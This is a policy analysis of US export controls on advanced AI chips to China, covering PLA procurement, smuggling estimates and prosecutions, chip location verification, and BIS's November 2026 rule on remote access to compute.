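Engineers usually don't train AI models to simulate warheads or hypersonic missiles (those that fly at more than five times the speed of sound). Their programs solve equations for the flow of air, heat or exploding material, mostly with 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors would otherwise build up over millions of steps. The missile doesn't need to carry the chips used for this, since the simulation produces only a design.

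The export threshold is a poor measure of how well a chip runs simulations, because AI chips reach their highest TPP with short numbers. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a TPP of 4,992, but only 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations, a TPP of 1,248. A chip built only for simulation could match the A100 at this work and stay far below the threshold of 4,800. BIS therefore added a separate control in 2022 on parts for Chinese supercomputers that can perform 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second, which takes about 1,500 H100s.

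China showed in 2016 that it could build the world's fastest supercomputer without American processors. Sunway TaihuLight ran at 93 quadrillion operations a second on chips designed in China. Useful weapons work needs much less computing power. In 2000 the fastest machine at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had a peak speed of about 12 trillion 64-bit operations a second. A single H100 chip has a peak of 67 trillion.

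More computing power still lets engineers simulate in finer detail, or test a thousand missile shapes instead of ten. They can also train a model on past simulations to predict the results of new ones in a fraction of the time, and AI chips are better suited to this. The restrictions therefore affect the speed and detail of China's simulations more than its ability to run them.

### What the Chinese military has tried to buy

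The PLA's requests for restricted chips suggest that it has a use for them. WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, analysed more than 3,800 procurement records of the Chinese military and government from 2019 to 2025 and published the main results in *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It found more than 540 records that name an AI chip by model, examined twenty purchases in detail, and used company registers to trace 374 firms behind the deals.

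| Chip | Records that name it | Position under US rules |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 177 | Restricted since autumn 2022 |
| A800 | 70 | Legal to export until October 2023 |
| H100 | 58 | Restricted since autumn 2022 |
| H800 | 17 | Legal to export until October 2023 |

The A100 and A800 account for about 46 per cent of the records that name a model. The buyers included the Rocket Force, the Air Force and the Cyberspace Force, as well as laboratories. In January 2024 a Cyberspace Force unit asked for servers with A100-class chips and required them to run hashcat, a password-cracking program. Another cyber unit bought A100s and A800s in 2023, along with security equipment from Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and other American firms. WireScreen takes this combination as a sign that the unit was building a range for practising attacks. The largest contract, worth 396 million yuan (about $55 million),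 was for a cluster of 474 computers at the National University of Defense Technology, which has been on an American blacklist since 2015.

The title of WireScreen's study says that the PLA "has been acquiring" these chips. Journalists who covered the study were more cautious. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) says the PLA tried to acquire them, and The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* says military agencies "attempted to purchase" them. A procurement record may be a request for bids, a contract award or a notice that the tender failed, and even an award does not prove that the chips arrived. WireScreen reports failed tenders and suppliers who ran short, but not how many. Its summary of the full study, *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), concludes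 that the controls caused "friction and shortages" but did not end the military's access.

The counts could be too high, because they start in 2019 and some of the 177 records for the A100 may predate the ban. They could also be too low, because secret purchases leave no public record and some buyers asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands to make the deal look domestic.

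CSET's studies are better evidence of what the PLA wants the technology for. Probasco and colleagues used keyword searches and a language model to find more than 9,000 AI-related PLA requests from 2023 and 2024. The model also translated the requests, and the researchers then read a large share of them by hand. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapon system. The researchers think the PLA published them partly to attract companies that had never worked for it. The collection is therefore good evidence of experiments with commercial products but reveals almost nothing about large secret programmes.

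For the same two years, CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* counts 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded. Nobody has matched the awards to the requests, and some awards may go unpublished. Even so, the difference in numbers is a reason not to treat every request as a purchase.

McFaul and Bresnick turned to chips in April 2026. They write of hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026, but give only a few in detail:

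- In July 2024 a unit asked for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could also provide V100 or A100 chips. That is 10,000 processor cores for about six weeks. Buyers of simulation time usually count in core hours, so this may not have been for AI at all.
- In May 2025 a laboratory asked for sixteen H100s, to model with two Chinese language models how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors.
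- In July 2025 a buyer asked for a server with H20 chips to simulate a "demonstration and verification system", which could mean the modelling of weapons.

Sixteen H100s running at peak speed would need more than six years to repeat the training run for DeepSeek-V3, but they are enough to run or adapt a finished model.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security risks of trade with China, reached a stronger conclusion in its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November. The report has a chapter on China's effort to control AI technology "from Wafer to Weights". AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) reports the Commission's finding that the PLA was trying to evade the controls to get chips for "intelligentised warfare", its term for the use of AI in weapons, command and logistics.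 *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Commission's judgement that China's gap in computing power is "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls". That judgement is about the whole country's supply and does not identify any weapon that was delayed.

*算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告* (吳, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, adds that procurement records from 2019 to 2025 show military bodies asking for A100, H100, H800 and H200 chips for cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development. WireScreen's evidence covers the same years, so the two may overlap or be identical. The CSET studies also share authors and rely largely on the same kind of document. This evidence establishes that parts of the PLA want restricted chips, but how many they have and what they could not do without them remain unknown.

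### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia says the PLA does not depend on its products. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips for security reasons and does not need them to build up its forces. A spokesman told Reuters that China "has more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications". He said that small numbers of old, second-hand chips enabled nothing new, and that nobody could use restricted chips in military systems without support, software or maintenance.

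The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but a good deal of evidence supports the claim. Many of the requests in CSET's collection specify domestic technology. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, examined several hundred tenders from six months of 2025 and found that the PLA was using more contractors who claim to rely only on Chinese hardware. Reuters could not confirm this independently. If the drone and satellite figures are roughly right, China can equip both without Nvidia's restricted chips.

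The claim is weaker for research. In two years of patent filings by the National University of Defense Technology and seven universities with defence ties, Reuters found 35 that mentioned Nvidia's A100 and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. The universities may have bought the A100s before the ban, and may have preferred them only because Nvidia's software is familiar. But Zhu Qichao, a senior colonel who leads a research centre at the defence university, told Reuters that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree". The claim is weakest for language models. A PLA unit can run DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips, but DeepSeek was able to build that model because it had Nvidia hardware.

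### Few chips for the army, many for the industry

The quantities suggest a more general objection than Nvidia's. If the PLA needs few chips, Beijing can supply it first, from whatever China makes or smuggles in, and leave the shortage to civilian companies. Even if all 474 computers in WireScreen's largest contract held eight AI chips each, they would contain 3,792 chips in total. If each of the roughly 540 records that name a model stood for 100 chips, a generous assumption given that one laboratory asked for sixteen, the total would be 54,000. Bresnick writes that Huawei would reportedly make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, a number he considers tiny beside American output. The PLA's hypothetical demand over seven years would take about 7 per cent of them.

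Defenders of the controls answer that the PLA depends on a civilian industry that needs far more chips than it does. As far as McFaul and Bresnick know, commercial laboratories, not the government, develop China's most capable models, which the PLA then adopts. Defenders therefore argue that an embargo on the army alone would achieve little, whereas a chip shortage at DeepSeek or Alibaba would eventually leave the army with a worse model. The scale of civilian demand supports their argument. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 Chinese companies were renting the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s abroad in clusters fit for training the most advanced models. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that the leading laboratories still used Nvidia hardware for their flagship models, especially early in training,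 although DeepSeek was training its next model on Huawei's.

Beijing could respond by gathering chips into one national project. A training run of 10^26 operations would take 100 days on only about 2 per cent of the computing capacity Chinese companies were renting. So a shortage that badly hurts the industry could still leave enough chips to train a single military model. But developers also make many trial runs before the final one, and the next American model would soon surpass the one China had trained. The project would also take chips and engineers from the companies whose progress it needed.

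The reply works only where the army gains from a better general model. In AFP's *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, Jia Zijian, the founder of a Chinese education company, said that even firms that train their own specialised models "don't need very high-end computing power". A drone maker is in much the same position, so cutting off DeepSeek's chip supply would not make a drone's detector any worse.

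### How far chip controls can slow each system

| System | Hardware for training | Hardware in use | Possible effect of chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations by a frontier model | Tens of thousands of restricted chips for months | Many restricted chips in a data centre | Large |
| Language model for commanders | About 2,000 restricted chips for two months, by a civilian company | One chip to a few dozen | Moderate |
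| Nuclear and hypersonic simulation | Usually none | Up to thousands of chips, not necessarily AI chips | Small to moderate |
| Analysis of satellite images | One chip to a few hundred | A handful | Small |
| Drone that follows its target | One gaming computer for days | A module with a TPP of about 160 | Almost none |

Frontier cyber operations have the greatest need for restricted chips. Training and running the models both require large numbers of these chips, and attackers benefit from better models as long as defenders keep improving theirs. The language model for commanders ranks lower, although it may start as the same model, because an army can keep using last year's version for translation and planning, or get a published (open-weight) model without doing any training.

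Simulation and satellite image analysis come next, though their order is less certain. Simulation ranks higher because large simulations can use thousands of chips at once and fall under a separate American control, but China's own supercomputers might justify reversing the order. If analysts come to rely on large models that can discuss an image, instead of detectors that only mark it, satellite image analysis would rank closer to language models.

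The drone's place at the bottom of the ranking is the most certain. Limiting data-centre chips will give a state almost no extra time to agree on rules for autonomous weapons, unless the weapons depend on a much larger model than is needed to recognise and follow a tank.

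## Smuggling and the limits of enforcement

The second premise is that the United States can keep restricted chips from China's armed forces. Whether this holds depends partly on how many chips they can get, because the military systems that rely most on these chips need thousands of them.

Nobody now seriously disputes that some chips are being smuggled into China. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, senators quoted back to Nvidia's Jensen Huang his November 2025 claim that the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Huang said at the hearing that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. The dispute is now over how many chips get through. In October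 2026 Nvidia still called the known diversion insignificant compared with the capacity China already had, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

### How a seller loses sight of a chip

Nvidia sells many of its chips to manufacturers that build them into servers. The manufacturers sell the servers to distributors or cloud companies, which may use them, rent them out or resell them. Huang told the senators that the smuggled chips came from "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

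Diversion often begins with a sale that looks legal. Until BIS changed its rules in November 2026, a company in Singapore or Malaysia could buy restricted chips without a licence, unless its parent was in China or another restricted country. The company may then resell the servers containing the chips, and they may change hands again before someone ships them to China. American law still applies to the chips, but BIS does not automatically learn of a sale between two firms in Malaysia. Dealers in China can sell the chips openly because Chinese law does not forbid it.

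C4ADS, a Washington research group that traces illicit networks through public records, studied these routes in *Covert Compute* (2026). The report describes shipments through third countries, companies whose real owners are hard to identify, and purchases by Chinese universities. A university can give a plausible civilian reason for wanting the chips, even if it also works for the defence industry. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* adds that the chips are often a small part of a large order for many products, and that the sellers are often regional firms with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. In one contract, a research institute under China's industry ministry ordered four A100s from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

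Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls depend on someone being able to check who uses a chip after the sale and notice when it moves through a third country. The controls provide no way to do either, so after the first sale BIS has to rely on paperwork, tips and visits.

### How many chips reach China

C4ADS counted chips it could find in documents. Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million, or roughly $30,000 each, according to contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Trade records from 2023 to 2025 showed 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. If the shipped chips were priced the same as those in the contracts, the two sets of records cover only about 500 chips.

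C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, since it counted only chips named in the records. It could also have overcounted a little, because one of its examples is a tender that the university had not yet awarded, and a Chinese reseller may deliver chips that entered the country before the ban. The gap between these 500 chips and the estimates below is so wide that the records are useful mainly as evidence of how chips travel. C4ADS had already searched more than 100,000 procurement documents for The New York Times in 2024 and found 12 state-affiliated buyers.

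In 2026 Reuters reviewed Chinese projects that use restricted chips and are together worth more than $3 billion. That would buy about 100,000 chips at $30,000 each. The number smuggled could be lower, because project costs can include buildings, power supplies and ordinary computers, and some of the chips may have arrived legally. It could also be higher, because such a review misses projects whose owners don't disclose their hardware.

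Researchers cannot observe most smuggling directly, so they have to model the total. In 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90 per cent range from 20,000 to 800,000. They multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sold in a year. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses similar inputs for 2024, with between 38 and 150 dealers each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. Multiplying the two low figures gives about 8,000 chips and multiplying the two high ones gives 1.8 million, which helps explain why the range is wide.

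The dealer counts come largely from two newspaper investigations in 2024. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. Dealers may exaggerate their stock or offer the same chips twice, which would make the CNAS estimate too high. The estimate would be too low if many buyers import chips without a dealer.

Epoch AI combined a model of this market with a second model based on court documents and news reports about particular smugglers. Those cases add up to the computing power of almost 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and increased it to allow for undiscovered smuggling. Its combined estimate through 2025 is the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

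| Period | Estimate by | Chips | H100-equivalents (90 per cent range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 (189,000 to 1,289,000) |

The rough agreement among the three groups is weaker confirmation than it looks. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and one of Epoch AI's two methods modelled the Chinese market much as CNAS had. The other method depends on a guess, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, that authorities and journalists discover about a quarter of all diversion. Epoch AI considers any discovery rate from 10 to 80 per cent plausible, and with the same known cases, a rate of 10 per cent implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80 per cent.

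The known cases are uncertain. Two of them, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diverted or missing chips. No court had established either case when Epoch AI published the list in April 2026.

Epoch AI's central estimate implies that smuggled chips made up about a third of all AI compute in China at the end of 2025. Given its figures for legal imports and domestic production, the full range of its estimate implies a share from about a fifth to well over half. Even a fifth is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's claim that smuggling is negligible.

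### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI lists the other 50,000 as missing. They may be in China, but the two counts do not show where they went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went there.

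The Commerce and Justice departments gave the official account in a joint statement (Department of Justice, 2026). Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation. The departments promise action against "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" but do not allege a crime.

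Accounts of what happened next differ. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, the New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the June listing. Nvidia answered that the Commerce Department had allowed the shipments. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, recounts the newspaper's report that Commerce stopped its own inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to a Justice Department request, and both accounts could be true.

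Singapore has investigated whether the company falsely declared the destination of servers that went to Malaysia and perhaps onward, and Malaysia has opened its own inquiry, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, a blacklist of firms that need a licence for American technology and can expect to be refused one. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not find that any took place. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to the Chinese internet company Alibaba, which says the listing is a mistake, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

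Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Jensen Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating, and that the "no sell" listing came after some attempts to inspect shipments were obstructed. He had briefly lost his job that November after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him and who left Megaspeed in August 2025. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that American officials disagree about whether she worked for Chinese intelligence. Beijing calls the claim baseless.

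### Two prosecutions

The clearest proof of smuggling comes from a much smaller case, in which Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Justice Department said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Epoch AI, citing the plea deal, reports that 1,776 H100s reached China.

The largest case concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. In 2026 prosecutors charged several people at the company with sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. Prosecutors allege, but have not yet proven, that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025 and that the front company diverted most of what it ordered. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers reached China.

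In their November 2026 statement, the Commerce and Justice departments counted 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration and presented this as a strong record. The defendants faced real legal risk, but investigators usually reach the seller after the chips have left. The Hao Global plea did not bring the 1,776 H100s back, and a buyer in China faces little danger from an American court.

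### What BIS can check

BIS is a small agency for a trade of this size. In the 2025 fiscal year it had a budget of about $191 million and fewer than 600 staff, who also control exports of machine tools, aircraft parts and much else. The servers in the Supermicro indictment alone were worth 13 times that budget. In 2025 BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The administration asked Congress to give BIS about $300 million for 2026.

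The officer's main tool is an end-use check, a visit to confirm that the buyer exists and that the goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. The check needs the host government's cooperation, and it shows only where the chips are on that day. If a data centre's next visit is six months away, finding every server in place reveals little about where the servers will be five months later.

More officers would help, but some of the limits are political. Outlook India's *US Blacklists Singapore-Based Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Espionage Probe And Alice Huang Ties* reports that the Megaspeed listing was the first addition to the Entity List since October 2025. In June 2026 the administration had decided against listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, because it did not want to raise tensions with Beijing. President Trump suggested that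 his commerce secretary might have delayed action on Megaspeed for a similar reason. This is a problem for using the controls to buy time for negotiations, because the better the talks go, the more a government may hesitate to enforce the controls.

### Finding a chip by its response time

A chip could also report on itself. A trusted server sends it a random number over the internet, and the chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its circuits and returns it. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance, and because only that chip has the key, another machine cannot easily answer for it. The server measures how long the exchange takes.

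Light travels through fibre-optic cable at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so

greatest possible distance = 200 × t / 2 = 100t kilometres,

where t is the round trip in milliseconds. Suppose a server in Singapore gets an answer in 3 milliseconds from a chip that is supposed to be in southern Malaysia. The chip is then at most 300 kilometres away. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, the answer would have taken at least 26 milliseconds.

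A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but no connection can make it seem closer. A fast enough reply therefore shows that the chip is not in China. A slow reply doesn't establish where the chip is, so it is only a reason to test again or send an inspector. The trusted servers have to be near the chips for this to work. Hanoi is about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to reply to a server in the city within 1.5 milliseconds, including the time it takes to sign the reply.

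Recent Nvidia data-centre chips already contain a suitable key. The method can still fail if somebody extracts the key, but this is difficult and would have to be done separately for each chip. It can also fail if the owner disconnects the chip. If a chip stopped responding, BIS would at least know which data centre to visit, which is more than it learns from a sales record.

### The Chip Security Act

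The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require tracking of this kind for advanced chips sold abroad. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March 2026 that the requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could of course do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

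Nvidia has since moved some way towards tracking. On 30 November 2026 it announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt Fleet Intelligence, its data-centre monitoring software, which can locate chips for government audits (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Eastland also reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the lawmakers involved to agree to add the bill to the annual defence act. Congress had not passed that act by 4 December, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

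The bill would let the Commerce Department accept "periodic on-site audits" instead of response-time checks and give it up to a year to impose a requirement, according to the text a House committee approved in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners can prepare for inspections they can predict, and that nuclear inspectors come unannounced for this reason. The objection seems right. Infobae reports that CSET also found response-time checks to be the cheapest option, so Commerce would have little reason to choose a weaker one.

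Even a strict version of the bill would only locate chips, not disable any that turned up in China. Foster plans to propose a further law next year under which an advanced chip would need a valid licence to run. The bill would also do little about chips already sold, because it applies to exports after the requirement takes effect.

### Does leakage defeat the policy?

Smuggling mostly meets the needs of small military buyers. One Chinese military laboratory requested sixteen H100s, which cost about half a million dollars, and a buyer with a defence budget can pay double. Dealers told The New York Times of orders for 200 or 300 chips at a time, and one described an order for 2,000, about the size of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3. WireScreen found contracts for restricted chips at Tsinghua University that ran to May 2026, more than three and a half years after the first ban, and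 Costello found military buyers similarly persistent.

The argument that enforcement helps by making smuggling harder is stronger for the largest projects. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. The 29,000 H100s needed for a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days would cost about $870 million at $30,000 each, and up to twice that on the black market. The difference would matter to a large Chinese company, though a government that badly wanted the model could pay it. Time and quantity are probably greater obstacles. A developer has to gather thousands of matching chips from several sellers, without the manufacturer's support, and any seller may be prosecuted in the United States before delivering them all.

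The Supermicro allegations weaken this argument because they involve about 80,000 chips going through one front company. If most of those reached China, smugglers can supply even the largest projects. Yet China as a whole remained short of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they were a third of China's compute, China had less than a tenth of the world's. It would presumably have bought far more chips on an open market.

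Tighter rules also increase the incentive to smuggle. After the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, more than $1 billion of smuggled chips reached China in about three months, according to the Financial Times. Epoch AI converts this to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Legal H20 sales had supplied about 220,000 in little more than a year, so smugglers were delivering chips at nearly the same rate. Some of this smuggling would have happened anyway, so the restriction did cut China's supply, but by less than the amount of lost legal sales.

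If effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, smuggled chips shorten the delay by a little under two months when they make up a third of China's compute. At the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling, they shorten it by nearly four months. Smuggling on this scale would remove a good part of a seven-month delay, but not all of it. It would also leave any later inspectors with several hundred thousand untracked chips to find.

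## Access without owning the chips

A Chinese developer can benefit from restricted chips without smuggling them. It can rent chips in another country and use them over a network (remote access), or it can start from a model that someone else has trained.

### Why renting was mostly lawful

American export rules apply to goods, software and technical information that go from one country to another. If an engineer in Beijing logs in to a server that Nvidia shipped to Malaysia, the server stays in Malaysia and the engineer receives only the results, which may include a finished model. BIS told companies in January 2009 that providing computing capacity this way fell outside its rules, and repeated the advice in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced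 AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider does not send the user "any commodity, software, or technology".

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad, in force since 17 November 2023, applies to exports of the chips. A Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba would therefore need a licence to buy H100s, but apparently not to rent them from a Malaysian company.

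BIS did set one limit in May 2025, when it announced that supplying chips to a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for possible use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025). A seller that sees a red flag has to look into it but can go ahead if it finds an innocent explanation.

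In November 2026 BIS claimed that some past rentals had been illegal. The 2023 rule covers chips exported "for an entity" based in China. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now says the rule always covered chips for a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the compute, and it wants violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable", which seems fair given the advice of 2009 and 2014.

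### How much compute China rents

In December 2025 the Chinese internet company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Measured by TPP, these chips equal about 34,000 H100s, more than the 29,000 needed for a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. Carnegie also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, and that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity for five to seven years.

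The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) takes these figures from Nikkei Asia and does not explain how the institute calculated them.

ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.2 million rented H100-equivalents can be compared with China's total, which its *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts at about 2.8 million. Counting chips and estimating how much compute Chinese models need both led to that total. Rented chips make up 30 per cent of everything China can use if the total excludes them, and 43 per cent if it includes them. The comparison is rough, because the estimates may refer to different months and the second method involved a good deal of guessing, but a quarter does not look exaggerated.

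Effective compute at the frontier is growing 15-fold a year, so rented chips shorten the delay by about 1.3 months if they supply a quarter of China's compute, and by 1.8 months if they supply a third. These figures probably understate the effect on the largest training runs, because Chinese companies can rent better chips than they can buy. Nvidia is not allowed to sell its Blackwell chips, such as the B200, to Chinese customers, and licences for the older H200 reportedly allow up to 75,000 chips per customer. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that no such cap applied to renting, even for Blackwells.

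China could not quickly replace the rented chips with its own. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei's 2026 output would match between 62,000 and 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. That is about 210,000 to 550,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of ChinaTalk's estimate of what Chinese companies are renting.

ChinaTalk has also doubted that Chinese companies can use overseas chips for large training runs, because signals take so long to travel between China and the data centre. A reader of ChinaTalk replied that the delay should not hinder training, and that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle. The reader is probably right about the delay, because during training the chips mainly exchange data with one another, and engineers in China only have to start the run and watch it.

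The data problem is worse for an army, which will not want to put secret radar recordings on a computer in Malaysia. But a civilian company can train a general model abroad on public text and send it home, where the army can adapt it to secret data on a few chips of its own. Sending a file the size of DeepSeek-V3, 671 gigabytes, takes about an hour and a half over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Carnegie also counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that themselves sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries.

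### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the government released BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. BIS justifies it on the grounds that China and other countries could use rented compute to develop weapons and conduct cyber-espionage.

The rule requires a licence to supply restricted chips to a data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". This is the sum of the TPP of all the chips those companies can use there. The companies are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

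A Japanese data centre that rented 500 H100s to Tencent and 300 to Alibaba would need a licence, although neither customer would exceed the limit alone. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the total is about 12.7 million. The operator could not avoid the requirement by dividing the chips between two buildings that share work over a network, because BIS counts "linked data centres" together. If it imported the chips for a Japanese customer and later switched them to Tencent, it would need a licence for the change even though the chips were already installed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

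A supplier legally "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true. It is supposed to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the centre refuses to provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about any violation. This leaves much of the checking to companies, which is sensible because BIS has so few inspectors. But the supplier depends on what the data centre tells it, and smugglers have already shown how well a shell company can hide its owners.

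Data centres that were already providing "significant" compute to these companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence, or they face "future export restrictions". Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule does not specify what happens to a centre that applies but has no licence by then.

BIS exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show each user. The exemption does not cover systems that generate new content, and the supplier has to report the arrangement. This would help a company like ByteDance, whose apps rely on recommendations, but someone would have to check that the chips were not also used to train language models.

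The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries where most buyers need a licence for restricted chips, whatever the intended use. American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. The rule mainly targets smuggling, but it also gives BIS a say over new data centres in the region where Chinese companies rent most heavily.

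How much the rule restricts access depends on which licences BIS grants. BIS promises to review applications from data centres "case by case" but gives no criteria. It is stricter about purchases by Chinese-owned companies abroad, which in January 2026 it continued to presume it would refuse (Federal Register, 2026). A company that would probably be refused 2,000 chips might therefore still get permission to rent them. If BIS approves most applications, Washington will learn who is renting chips, but the rule will not delay anyone much.

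BIS may also lack the legal power to enforce all of this. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access through cloud services, but it has not become law. WilmerHale points out that BIS itself campaigned for the act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement between departments. The rule is interim and open to public comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS could still change it.

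### What a renter can do below the threshold

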